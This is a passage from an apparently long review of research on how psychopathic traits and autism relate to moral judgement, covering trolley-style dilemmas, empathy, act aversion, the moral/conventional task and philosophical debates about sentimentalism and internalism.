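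In the largest sample, 16% would push the man. Their average score for empathic concern was 20.5, compared with 24.4 for those who refused. The gap was similar for smothering a crying baby to save a group in hiding (20.8 against 24.5) and for killing a patient to transplant his organs (19.9 against 24.5). The differences are about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations. The paper reports lower figures, from 0.46 to 0.64, apparently because it uses a formula meant for groups of equal size. None of the other three scores differed significantly between those who accepted and those who refused these personal harms. Empathic concern made no significant difference in impersonal cases.

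People who refused even to divert the trolley were no more sympathetic than those who would divert it but not push. Unusually high sympathy therefore does not seem to explain the strictest refusals, even though unusually low sympathy is associated with accepting the sacrifice.

Low empathic concern was not associated with breaking rules in general. In the smallest sample, 62% said they would falsely claim personal expenses as business expenses to save on tax, and they had about as much empathic concern as those who would not. But tax fraud has no visible victim, so a killing for selfish gain would have been a better comparison. It would have shown whether low empathic concern makes people accept any kind of violence or only violence that saves lives.

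Later work has also found the difference between personal and impersonal cases. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* (2026) found that higher empathic concern raised the odds of refusing a personal sacrifice (odds ratio 1.45, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.81) but not an impersonal one (0.96), whether or not the person judging had a stake in the outcome.

Sympathy could in principle favour the five workers as much as the man on the bridge. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews four studies from 2020 in which Körner and colleagues tested this with the CNI model. Empathic concern was associated with sensitivity to moral norms but not with sensitivity to consequences. In the CNI dilemmas, following the norm means protecting one particular person, such as the infected student, even when many others are at risk. Sympathetic people therefore seem to favour the individual the story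 focuses on.

Low empathic concern could by itself produce a link between psychopathy and accepting the personal sacrifice as large as the one observed. In Gleichgerrcht and Young's samples, empathic concern correlated with refusing the sacrifice at about 0.22 to 0.30. Burghart and Mier found that primary psychopathy on the Levenson scale correlates with empathic concern at −0.49. If primary psychopathy affected answers only through low empathic concern, it should correlate with accepting the sacrifice at about 0.11 to 0.15, the product of the two figures. That is close to the average of 0.16 in Marshall and colleagues' meta-analysis. However, the calculation combines different samples, so it cannot show that low empathic concern does produce the link.

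The callous offenders in Hauser and colleagues' study were less willing than others to make the sacrifice. This does not fit the idea that weaker sympathy makes people more willing, because callous people should be the least sympathetic.

### Reluctance to carry out the act

A person may also recoil from the act of pushing, apart from any thought of what happens to the man. Psychologists call this reaction act aversion and distinguish it from outcome aversion, the dislike of seeing or imagining someone get hurt.

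James Blair's *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (2007) proposes an account of how people acquire act aversion. When a small child hits another child, the other child's crying is unpleasant to hear. After enough such experiences, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant even when nobody is crying. The amygdala learns the association and passes it to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which uses it to guide decisions. On this account, the learning goes wrong in psychopathy because the amygdala responds too weakly to other people's distress. Adults with psychopathic traits should then be low in both sympathy and act aversion.

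*Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested whether act aversion exists by asking people to carry out violent acts that could not hurt anyone. Participants hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The researchers explained each time that the act was pretend. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third made similar movements with no violent meaning, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

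The researchers estimated how much participants' blood vessels tightened, a sign of stress, by dividing average blood pressure by the amount of blood the heart pumps. The table shows the average change from rest, in the researchers' units.

| Group | While thinking about the action beforehand | In the minute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend violence | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend violence | 34 | 10 |
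| Performed harmless actions | 29 | −28 |

People who performed the acts reacted significantly more than those who watched, even before the first act. The imagined injuries were the same for both groups, so the difference suggests that the thought of a victim's suffering was not the only thing that upset people. When asked about their mood, though, the two groups reported about the same amount of negative feeling.

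Performing an attack differs from watching one in other ways, such as the embarrassment of doing it to a stranger. Patil (2015), in *Trait psychopathy and utilitarian moral judgement*, describes a later experiment that avoids this problem. Participants who fired a pretend gun the usual way, with a finger on the trigger, were more aroused than those who pulled the trigger with a string. Both groups fired the gun, so the familiar movement itself seems to matter.

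It is less clear that this reaction determines how people answer dilemmas. Across all three groups in Cushman and colleagues' experiment, participants whose blood vessels tightened more were less willing to sacrifice someone (a correlation of −0.32). If act aversion explained this correlation, it should have been strongest among those who performed the violence. It was −0.36 in that group and −0.49 among those who watched, but each group had only about 25 people, so the difference may be due to chance. In another experiment, the researchers measured the same reaction while people counted backwards in sevens. The reaction correlated at −0.31 with accepting a sacrifice on a lifeboat. The measure may therefore reflect how strongly someone reacts to stress of any kind.

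### Act aversion and psychopathic traits

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) devised a questionnaire that measures the two aversions separately, and Patil gave a version of it to 404 Italian speakers. In one item on act aversion, respondents rate how upsetting it would be to hold a gun to a friend's head and pull the trigger when both people know the gun is empty. In another, on outcome aversion, they rate listening to someone have a tooth pulled without anaesthetic. Patil's participants also completed the Levenson psychopathy scale and rated the sacrifice in the footbridge case and in an impersonal case where they could divert toxic fumes from five hospital patients to one.

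People with higher psychopathy scores found both kinds of event less upsetting and both sacrifices more acceptable. The callous side of psychopathy accounted for this, and the impulsive side explained nothing further. People with lower act aversion also found the push more acceptable. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables passes through a third, act aversion explained part of the link between psychopathic traits and the footbridge answer. It did not explain a significant part of the link in the fumes case.

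Act aversion explained only a small part of the link between callousness and higher ratings for the push. For each extra point on the callousness scale, the odds of a higher rating rose by 7.0%. After Patil controlled for act aversion, they still rose by 5.6%, roughly four-fifths of the original increase.

Patil found no significant connection between outcome aversion and either answer. He suggests that a dislike of suffering favours neither option, because somebody suffers whatever the decision-maker does. This result does not count against sympathy, because the outcome aversion questions ask how upset the respondent would be, which is closer to personal distress than to empathic concern. Personal distress made no difference in Gleichgerrcht and Young's samples either. The result also does not show that act aversion matters more than outcome aversion. In the footbridge case, the coefficients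 were −0.21 for act aversion and −0.13 for outcome aversion, and their confidence intervals overlap a good deal.

Act aversion and sympathy seem to influence people's answers separately. Patil reports that Miller and colleagues put both into one analysis and found that each predicted the answers. Patil did not measure empathic concern, so his own study cannot show how much act aversion and sympathy each contribute to the link with psychopathy.

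The meta-analysis includes a sample of 404 people with a correlation of only 0.03 between psychopathy and sacrificial choices. If this is Patil's sample, the figure is probably too low. Patil's regression coefficients were 0.028 for the fumes case and 0.038 for the footbridge case, but these give the effect of a one-point increase in psychopathy score. As correlations, they are about 0.13 and 0.18.

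### Bodily warnings

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily reactions help people avoid bad decisions, an idea called the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain stores the bodily reaction with the memory of the choice. If a similar choice comes up later, the reaction returns in a weaker form, such as a sinking feeling or sweaty palms, and steers the person away. In a card game often used to test the hypothesis, people with strong psychopathic traits did not develop these reactions to the risky decks and kept choosing from them.

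If the same thing happens in moral dilemmas, people with psychopathic traits should sweat less at the thought of pushing the man, and this should explain their answers. Fagan, Kofler and colleagues tested this with 100 students in Brooklyn (*Somatic Marker Production Deficits Do Not Explain the Relationship between Psychopathic Traits*, 2020). The students had 45 seconds to think about each dilemma while the researchers measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with sweating.

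As predicted, students who scored higher on primary psychopathy accepted more personal harms (a correlation of 0.31), and so did students whose skin reacted less (−0.27). But psychopathy scores were almost unrelated to skin reactions (−0.09), so weak reactions could not explain the link between psychopathy and accepting harm. The researchers estimated that skin reactions accounted for about 5% of that link, and the data were over four times as likely if they accounted for none of it than if they accounted for some.

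With 100 students, the true correlation between primary psychopathy and skin reactions could be anywhere from about −0.29 to 0.12. Even at −0.29, skin reactions would account for only about a fifth of the link. More seriously, the students' skin conductance was lower on average while they considered a personal dilemma than in the 15 seconds before it appeared, so the recordings may partly show students calming down after the previous question. Sweating also shows only that someone is aroused, whether by excitement or dread.

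The study is still a useful comparison with the evidence from brain damage. Patients with ventromedial damage sweated less than usual over personal dilemmas and accepted more of the sacrifices. The students with psychopathic traits also accepted more, but their sweating was apparently normal. Fagan and colleagues suggest that such people may have the bodily reaction but pay no attention to it, because it is irrelevant to their immediate goal.

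Low anxiety might be another sign of weak emotional warnings. Koenigs and colleagues tested prisoners and found that only psychopathic men with low anxiety were more likely to accept personal harms. But Patil cites a study of people outside prison in which anxiety did not affect the link between psychopathic traits and sacrificial choices.

### Better reasoning

Someone may also accept the push after thinking hard about it. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies of whether people who reason better or enjoy reasoning make the sacrificial choice more often.

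They used questionnaires, logic puzzles and games that reward planning. In one game, players choose spaceships that each fly to one of two planets, where they may find treasure. The ships on offer vary from round to round, but the two planets stay the same. After doing well on the red planet, a player who plans can work out which new ship goes there, while one who merely repeats successful choices cannot.

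Results from ordinary dilemmas were inconclusive. In the five studies that used process dissociation, better reasoners showed more concern for outcomes. On average they were no less inclined to reject harm, although this varied between measures of reasoning. These studies are correlational, and the 68 experiments that tried to increase or reduce how much people thought hardly changed their answers. A habit of careful thought may still influence someone's moral views over many years, even if a few minutes of extra reflection does not.

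Reasoning does not explain why people with psychopathic traits accept the sacrifice. If it did, they should show more concern for outcomes than other people, but in studies that measure this concern separately, they show less or about the same. In *Cold or calculating?*, Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013) found that accepting sacrifices that most people reject was associated with enjoyment of effortful thinking and with psychoticism, a trait that involves aggression and a lack of concern for others. The two traits were unrelated to each other, so participants high in psychoticism were not especially likely to enjoy effortful thinking.

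People's views of killings by others support the same conclusion. In *When the killing has been done* (2020), participants judged people who had already killed someone. Participants with more psychopathic traits judged every killing that served a purpose to be more appropriate, especially killings meant to save more lives. But they also had more understanding for selfish killings, including ones where the victim need not have died. Someone who was only calculating the greatest benefit would have no reason to excuse selfish killings.

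### Brain imaging

Brain scans provide some evidence that psychopathic people may reason more. Glenn, Raine and Schug (2009), in *The Neural Correlates of Moral Decision-Making in Psychopathy*, reported weaker amygdala activity during dilemmas in a study with fewer than 20 participants. A letter in reply, *Do psychopathic patients use their DLPFC when making decisions in moral dilemmas?* (2009), noted that the study had not examined the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), a region at the side of the forehead that is active in deliberate reasoning. Glenn, Raine and colleagues then reported extra activity there in *Increased DLPFC activity during moral decision-making in psychopathy* (2009).

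Pujol and colleagues (2012) scanned 22 psychopathic offenders and 22 other men. According to Patil, the psychopathic men had less of the brain activity that accompanies thinking about oneself, which might mean that being moral matters less to their self-image. People with psychopathic traits do report this in questionnaires, but in an online study that Patil cites, it did not account for their sacrificial choices.

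The scans are weak evidence that psychopathic people feel less and reason more. The amygdala responds to many things besides the thought of harming someone, and extra activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex could come from working out the benefits, recalling a rule or considering which answer will make a good impression. More importantly, neither study found a link between psychopathy and participants' answers, so the differences in brain activity cannot explain a difference in choices. Both studies were also small, so the differences in activity may not be reliable.

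### Can mediation analysis show what causes the choice?

Patil's conclusion about act aversion depends on mediation analysis, as do several findings on alexithymia. The method assumes an order of causes that the data cannot confirm. Suppose psychopathic traits correlate at −0.30 with act aversion and at 0.16 with sacrificial choices, and act aversion correlates at −0.20 with those choices. If psychopathic traits come first and lower act aversion, then act aversion accounts for 31% of the link between psychopathic traits and the choices. If low act aversion comes first and makes people callous, then psychopathic traits account for 16% of the link between act aversion and the choices. Either result could be statistically significant in a large sample. Blair's account also suggests that poor learning from other people's distress could cause both psychopathic traits and low act aversion.

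Psychopathy questionnaires measure callousness among other traits, so low sympathy is by definition more a part of psychopathy than a result of it. Finding that low sympathy explains people's answers to the dilemmas would show which part of psychopathy matters, but not what causes it.

Experiments that change people's feelings give better evidence of causation. In one described by Gleichgerrcht and Young, showing people an upsetting picture, such as a crying baby, along with the dilemma strengthened their rejection of harm but didn't change their concern for outcomes. Patil cites a drug study in which raising serotonin made people less willing to sacrifice someone, especially those with high empathy, and another in which the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam made people more willing. Emotion therefore affects the answers, at least in people without marked psychopathic traits.

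Researchers could extend this to psychopathy by repeating the instruction to feel more concern for people in pain, which was given to 22 parolees in the brain-scan experiment. If offenders with high psychopathy scores made fewer sacrificial choices after being told to feel concern for the victim, that would be much stronger evidence that a lack of sympathy normally influences their answers.

### Different routes to the same answer

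Two people can accept the same number of sacrifices for different reasons, because each answer depends on the balance between the case for acting and the case against. Process dissociation estimates concern about outcomes (U) and rejection of harm (D) separately. A callous person might score 0.2 for U and 0.5 for D, and a reflective person 0.5 and 0.8. Both will accept 60% of the sacrifices that bring a net benefit. When the harm brings no net benefit, the callous person will accept it 40% of the time and the reflective person 10%.

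An average over a whole sample can hide these differences. Among students, many of those who accept the push may be reflective people with ordinary feelings about harm, and only a few may be callous. This would help explain why psychopathy scores predict the answers so poorly, even if a lack of sympathy strongly influences how callous people answer.

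## Do these groups understand moral rules, and does moral judgement need empathy?

A person may respond weakly to a moral norm because he does not know it or because it does not matter to him. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, favoured the second explanation after finding that psychopathic forensic patients answered dilemmas much like other men. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis, had earlier favoured the first. He compared psychopathy to colour-blindness. His patients used moral words fluently but, he thought, could not perceive what the words referred to.

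People with psychopathic traits and autistic people can usually tell which acts others consider wrong. Both groups differ from the average in finer judgements, such as how wrong it is to harm someone by accident, and they may differ in opposite directions. Philosophers have used both groups to argue about whether moral judgement depends on empathy, but neither side's view fits the evidence well.

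### Judging an act and choosing it

The Dutch dilemmas are a poor test of the claim that psychopaths know moral rules but do not care about them. Each dilemma ended with "Would you…?", so the men reported what they would do, not whether they thought it was right. If psychopathic men are indifferent to rules they know, their answers to this question should have differed from other men's. They did not, and the evidence for their indifference came from their crimes instead.

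Asking the same people both questions is more informative. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study in which 102 French university students, 91 of them women, said after each of ten sacrificial dilemmas whether the sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. Each ten-point increase in primary psychopathy on the Levenson scale was associated with about 49% higher odds of saying they would make the sacrifice (p = 0.029), but only about 9% higher odds of judging it acceptable (p = 0.601).

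The two questions measure different things. In five of the dilemmas, the victim was a relative, such as a cousin working on the side track. The students called sacrificing a relative acceptable about as often as sacrificing a stranger, but their odds of saying they would do it were two-thirds lower for a relative.

It is less certain that psychopathic traits affect only the choice. On the study's estimates, ten extra points could change the odds of "it is acceptable" by anything from a 22% fall to a 54% rise, and could raise the odds of "I would" by between 4% and 114%. These ranges overlap considerably, and the researchers did not report a test of whether the two effects differ. Larger studies have not found the same split. In Patil's study of 404 Italian speakers, people with more psychopathic traits rated the sacrifices more acceptable, and *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that psychopathy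 is linked to weaker sensitivity to norms with both kinds of question.

Tassy and colleagues also suggest that earlier studies disagreed because their questions were worded differently. They say that Cima and colleagues asked their Dutch patients to judge whether an act was moral, whereas studies that found a difference asked what people would do. But Cima and colleagues describe their question as "Would you X?", so the wording cannot explain their null result.

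### Personal standards and society's standards

Knowing right from wrong can also mean knowing what other people consider wrong. In *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments*, Luke and Gawronski separated this knowledge from people's own standards. They gave the CNI dilemmas to American online workers and asked some whether they personally found each action acceptable, and others whether society would.

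If people with psychopathic traits misunderstand society's standards, they should give unusual answers to both questions. If they understand those standards but do not share them, only their personal answers should be unusual. The results, as *Beyond Trolleyology* summarises them, differed between the three measures:

- For sensitivity to consequences, the link with psychopathy came mainly from a different understanding of what society accepts.
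- For general preference for inaction, it came from different personal standards.
- For sensitivity to moral norms, it came from both.

The idea that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care therefore fits only the results for preference for inaction, the least reliable of the three measures. For norms, which have the strongest link with psychopathy, people with more psychopathic traits differed both in what they accepted and in what they thought others would accept.

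The second difference may not reflect real ignorance. People often guess what others think from what they think themselves, so someone who sees little wrong with a killing may assume that society agrees. Careless answering would have a similar effect, whichever question people answered. Paying people to predict others' answers correctly would reduce both problems.

### The moral/conventional task

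Developmental psychologists have a more direct test of whether someone understands moral rules. In the moral/conventional task, participants consider acts that break a rule and say whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. As Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting another child is wrong whatever the teacher says. People also tend to regard moral violations as more serious than conventional ones, and to say they are wrong because of the harm they do.

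In 1995, James Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic patients and ten other offenders, and reported that the psychopathic patients were much worse at telling moral violations from conventional ones. They treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, saying that nobody's permission could make them acceptable. Blair had expected them to make the opposite mistake and treat hitting as a mere breach of convention.

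Some philosophers and psychologists attribute this to a lack of empathy. They argue that a person unmoved by a victim's suffering sees no special reason against hitting, so all the rules look alike to him. But this does not explain why the patients treated all the rules as moral rather than conventional. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, suggests that men in a secure hospital may have wanted to seem especially moral. He also points out that only six of the ten failed to make the distinction, so an influential conclusion depends on six people. A wish to seem moral less easily explains why, as Blair also found, the psychopathic patients seldom mentioned the victim's pain when they explained why an act was wrong.

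Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task to prevent offenders from calling everything wrong. They had 109 prisoners sort the acts into moral and conventional violations. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the prisoners sorted the acts, but intelligence and scores on some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

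That is a careful conclusion, because a person can sort the acts correctly without seeing the distinction themselves. An offender can learn which acts other people consider wrong regardless of the rules, just as a colour-blind driver can tell red from green by the position of the light. The forced choice removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it may also mean that the task measures knowledge of other people's moral judgements instead of the offender's own.

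Sackris says every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed, but not all the studies he cites are relevant to it. One is the Dutch study, which used dilemmas, and another is a 1997 experiment that he describes as measuring skin responses to pictures. He also cites a 2020 review by Larsen and colleagues, which found that people with a clinical diagnosis of psychopathy were "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgements. Marshall and colleagues, by contrast, found a small but significant link between psychopathy and moral judgement when they pooled 23 studies with 4,376 people. Both findings could be right, since studies with small samples usually miss a small difference. Neither supports the idea that psychopathic people are unable to tell right from wrong.

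Blair found in 1996 that autistic children could distinguish moral from conventional violations, even if they failed tests of whether they understood that other people can hold false beliefs. Ten years later, Alan Leslie, Ron Mallon and Jennifer DiCorcia tested whether autistic children simply disapprove of anything that makes someone cry. In one story, a child cries because another child eats her own biscuit. Neither the autistic children nor non-autistic preschoolers condemned the child who ate the biscuit, so their judgements took account of whether the crying child had a reasonable complaint.

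### Judging accidents

Stories about accidents show how much weight people give to what someone intended and how much to what happened. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, gave 48 short stories to 20 psychopathic prisoners and 25 others. In one, Grace puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" into her friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. In another version, the label says "toxic" but the powder is sugar, so Grace tries to kill her friend and fails. The men rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable), with these average results:

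| Type of act | Psychopathic prisoners | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Failed attempt to harm | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Accidental harm | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| Harmless act, no bad intention | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The groups differed only over accidents, which the psychopathic men found more acceptable (p about 0.05). A test of whether the difference was specific to accidents gave a somewhat clearer result (p = 0.02). The psychopathic men were more lenient in 37 of the 48 stories, so the difference did not come from a few odd stories. But 19 men with intermediate scores answered like the non-psychopathic group, and across all 64 men the correlation between psychopathy and leniency was only 0.22 (p = 0.08).

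Young and colleagues suggest that most people find a death so upsetting that they blame Grace a little even though she meant no harm. They suggest that psychopathic men react less to the victim's suffering and so judge Grace by her intention alone. If so, a weaker emotional reaction makes their judgement unusual but not worse. Grace had no way of knowing that the powder was poison, and many moral theories would excuse her completely.

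The researchers did not measure how the men felt about the victims, so their explanation is untested. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) gives it some indirect support. In its studies of people outside prison, those with more psychopathic traits were more lenient about acts that frighten someone, but they judged physical harm much as other people did. A person can condemn an injury by applying a familiar rule, whereas seeing what is wrong with frightening someone may depend more on imagining how the victim feels.

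Joseph Moran and colleagues had used the same stories with autistic adults in 2011, and found a difference in the other direction. Non-autistic adults thought a failed attempt to harm someone was worse than an accident, but the autistic adults did not reliably distinguish between the two. The autistic adults had passed a standard test of understanding false beliefs, but when they judged Grace, they seemed to give more weight to the death and less to her innocent mistake.

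Later results have been mixed. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* (Dempsey, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes research in which intention did less to reduce the blame assigned by autistic children and adolescents than by non-autistic ones. It also describes a study of people aged 7 to 24 that found no difference in blame between the two groups. In another study, both groups took more account of intention as they got older, so a sample with a wide age range could miss a difference that exists at some ages.

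If both findings about accidents hold up, a general lack of empathy can't easily explain them. The outcome seemed to matter less to the psychopathic prisoners, which would fit with weaker affective empathy, while the intention seemed to matter less to the autistic adults, which would fit with difficulty in using information about other people's minds. But each finding came from a small study, and the two teams recruited very different people. Giving the stories to both groups in one study, with comparison groups of similar age and intelligence, would be a much better test.

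### What autistic people care about morally

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, holds that people everywhere build their moralities from a few basic concerns. The standard questionnaire measures five: care for the vulnerable, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity, which includes purity and disgust.

Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 307 autistic and 415 non-autistic adults. Autistic people valued care as much as non-autistic people of the same sex did. Autistic women placed slightly more weight on fairness than non-autistic women and slightly less on loyalty and authority. Autistic and non-autistic men did not differ significantly on any of the five foundations.

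The questionnaire measures which values people endorse, not how they apply them, and the participants had volunteered through research websites. Still, people indifferent to others' suffering would be unlikely to give these answers. Dempsey and colleagues found similar results in a smaller study of children. They asked 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic children aged 8 to 12 how bad various acts were, such as punching someone or taking all the biscuits. The two groups gave similar ratings for all five kinds of violation. The autistic children showed only a trend towards wanting punishment more often for harmless oddities, such as eating soup with a fork.

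Autistic people may reach the same judgements in a different way. Haidt and the autism researcher Simon Baron-Cohen have each suggested that a person can become moral through empathy or through systemizing, the drive to analyse and build systems of rules. In a subgroup of Greenberg and colleagues' participants, autistic people who systemized more also valued fairness more (a correlation of 0.24), but non-autistic people showed no such link (−0.04). Systemizing was also almost unrelated to fairness in a separate sample of 7,595 people from the general population.

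However, autistic people may still use empathy. In the same subgroup, they had lower cognitive empathy than non-autistic people but similar affective empathy. Autistic people with more affective empathy also valued care more (a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.39 among non-autistic people). Systemizing accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how much autistic people value fairness, and affective empathy for only about 8% of the variation in how much they value care.

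### The argument from psychopathy, and Kennett's reply

Sentimentalists, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, hold that moral judgement depends on feeling. Several of them cite psychopathy as evidence, arguing that psychopaths reason normally but lack empathy and guilt, and that their defective moral judgement shows reason alone is not enough. Jesse Prinz, for example, thinks psychopaths lack ordinary moral concepts and only appear to understand morality.

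The argument from psychopathy that moral judgement requires empathy depends on psychopaths having both an emotional deficit and impaired moral judgement. The evidence for each is weaker than philosophers often assume. Researchers still dispute whether people who score high on the PCL-R have reduced empathy, and when Aharoni and colleagues had offenders sort moral from conventional wrongs, those with high scores did no worse than those with lower scores. Sentimentalists can point instead to the weaker sensitivity to norms among people with callous traits, but this is a difference of degree, far from a lack of moral concepts.

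Sackris objects more generally that the brain has no separate faculty for moral judgement, only general processes that people also use for other decisions. On his view, psychopaths could not lose only their moral judgement. If blunted emotion impaired it, they should also have trouble choosing food or clothes, since those choices depend on likes and dislikes.

This is a good objection to the idea of a broken moral faculty, but not to the claim that callous people feel less for others. A general process can go wrong on one subject because it lacks one kind of information. For example, someone who feels little when he sees another person in pain may still know what he wants to eat.

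In 2002, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett objected to sentimentalism on different grounds, in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*. She argued that if moral agency required empathy, autistic people who have serious difficulty with empathy could not be moral agents. Yet some of them are highly conscientious. They try to work out what they owe to others and are troubled to learn that they have hurt someone. Kennett concluded that psychopaths' moral failings must come from lacking something other than empathy.

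Her proposal draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that morality rests on reason. On this view, a moral agent cares about having good reasons for what she does and recognises that other people's interests give her such reasons. An autistic person can do this by deliberate reflection, even when she does not immediately see what someone else is feeling. Psychopaths seem to be bad at taking reasons seriously in general, since many of them disregard their own long-term interests as well as other people's. Lack of empathy does not explain why they disregard their own interests.

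The main response is that Kennett's example shows a lack of cognitive empathy, not affective empathy. An autistic woman who misses the signs that her friend is upset, but is horrified when the friend tells her, has affective empathy. If Hume's followers require only the emotional response, she is not a counterexample to their theory. Greenberg and colleagues' results support this response, at least for autistic people on average.

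Kennett's argument could still apply to some autistic people, because some do have low affective empathy, perhaps especially those with alexithymia. If these people were as conscientious as anyone else, that would count against versions of sentimentalism that require affective empathy. Average scores cannot show whether these people are as conscientious, because they may not reflect this subgroup. A researcher would have to find autistic people with low affective empathy and examine how they treat others.

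Another response separates concern from empathy. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that moral judgement needs a fairly simple emotional reaction to other people's distress, which requires little skill in inferring their mental states. A nurse can want a patient's pain to stop without feeling anything like pain herself. This distinction makes sentimentalism easier to defend and fits the finding that empathic concern predicts answers to personal dilemmas while personal distress does not.

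Victoria McGeer argues that the autistic conscientiousness Kennett describes is emotional. In her view, some autistic people have a passion for order, and moral rules matter greatly to them as part of that order. Kennett would call the same commitment respect for reasons. Because McGeer counts caring about reasons as a feeling, an experiment may do little to settle their disagreement.

### Must a moral judgement motivate?

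Philosophers disagree about whether a man who says that stealing is wrong, and then steals without hesitation, can sincerely judge it to be wrong. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation not to do it. Externalists think that a person can make the judgement and be completely unmoved, and they see the psychopath who knows an act is wrong but does not care as a real example.

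Internalists usually reply that such a man is not making a moral judgement, and that when he calls stealing "wrong" he means only that other people call it wrong. The philosopher Michael Smith takes this kind of view of psychopaths. But the reply can look circular, because it uses the man's lack of motivation to show that his judgement was not genuine. Externalists have the same difficulty if they call the judgement genuine just because he uses the right words.

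Victor Kumar tried to resolve the deadlock in 2016 with a test for moral judgement that does not involve motivation. He treats moral judgement as a natural psychological kind, which researchers can identify by its typical features. In his account, people who make a moral judgement treat the norm as serious, general, objective and independent of authority. Kumar argues that psychopaths do this only partly, so they have an impaired capacity for moral judgement and make what he calls proto-moral judgements.

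So psychopaths are not clear counterexamples to internalism, since their judgements are not fully moral. But Kumar does not think this vindicates internalism, because it cannot explain why psychopaths have their particular moral deficits.

Kumar's approach is attractive because it allows judgements to be moral to different degrees, as the evidence on psychopathic traits requires. What it implies about psychopaths depends on how they perform on tests such as the moral/conventional task. If Aharoni and colleagues are right that offenders with high psychopathy scores can distinguish moral from conventional rules, and if those offenders are expressing their own views rather than reporting other people's, Kumar's criterion would count their judgements as fully moral. Externalists could then use these offenders as counterexamples to internalism again, provided that their judgements really did not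 motivate them.

It is hard to establish that a psychopathic offender has no moral motivation at all. Internalism requires only that someone who judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it, and an offender may be somewhat reluctant to steal but want the money more. A criminal record shows that any such reluctance was too weak to prevent particular crimes, but it doesn't show that the reluctance was absent.

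### Could evidence settle the dispute?

Researchers would need to study people with no empathy to show that moral judgement requires it, and neither group fits that description. People higher in psychopathy have only moderately less affective empathy on average, and many autistic people have as much as non-autistic people do. If people in these groups make ordinary moral judgements, that is compatible with the view that a little empathy is enough, while slightly unusual judgements would show that empathy influences moral judgement, which even Kennett could accept.

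Brain injuries provide more extreme cases. Sackris mentions a man who lost his entire limbic system, a set of structures important for emotion that includes the amygdala. His understanding of morality was apparently unaffected. The patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage also still knew the ordinary moral rules, despite impaired empathy. These cases are evidence against the idea that people need a normal emotional response each time they judge an act to be wrong.

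They do not show that he could have learned to make such judgements without one. All these people grew up with undamaged brains, and Blair's account is about how children learn to avoid violence. A child who never found another child's crying unpleasant might learn the same rules but treat them all as conventions. Testing this would require measuring how very young children respond to distress, then following them until they are old enough to say whether a teacher's permission would make hitting acceptable.

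## Does the link with psychopathy count against utilitarianism?

The link with psychopathy does not count against utilitarianism as a theory of what is right, but it does count against the common practice in psychology of treating the sacrificial choice as correct and refusal as a mistake. Greene and others, by contrast, have argued that refusals deserve less trust because they come from emotion. That argument has other problems, and the findings on psychopathy add to them.

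### Bartels and Pizarro's argument

Bartels and Pizarro were responding to researchers who judged people's moral answers against a utilitarian standard. Some of these researchers described non-utilitarian answers as errors, and Greene and colleagues had compared gut refusals to racial stereotyping. By that standard, as many as 90% of the people in older studies got the footbridge case wrong. Bartels and Pizarro asked what the other 10% were like. Their argument has four steps:

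1. Suppose the sacrificial choice is correct, so that people who make it more often are better moral judges.
2. People who make it more often tend to be more callous and manipulative.
3. The dilemmas therefore give high marks to many people whom most of us would consider less moral than average.
4. A test that does this is a poor measure of how well people judge moral questions.

The second step is true, but Bartels and Pizarro exaggerate it when they write of answers endorsed "primarily" by people with such traits. Marshall and colleagues' meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.16 between psychopathy and accepting a sacrifice. At that correlation, if half a population accepts the sacrifice, about 45% of those who accept it are below average in psychopathy. Even with the correlation of 0.38 that Bartels and Pizarro found, about 38% still are.

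The conclusion about measurement does not depend on the stronger claim. Bartels and Pizarro recognise that some people accept the sacrifice after careful thought and others because killing troubles them less. They also imagine a man who likes the idea of pushing someone off a bridge, whether or not it saves anybody. He would get the highest utilitarian score on the footbridge case, so we can infer little about his moral judgement from that score.

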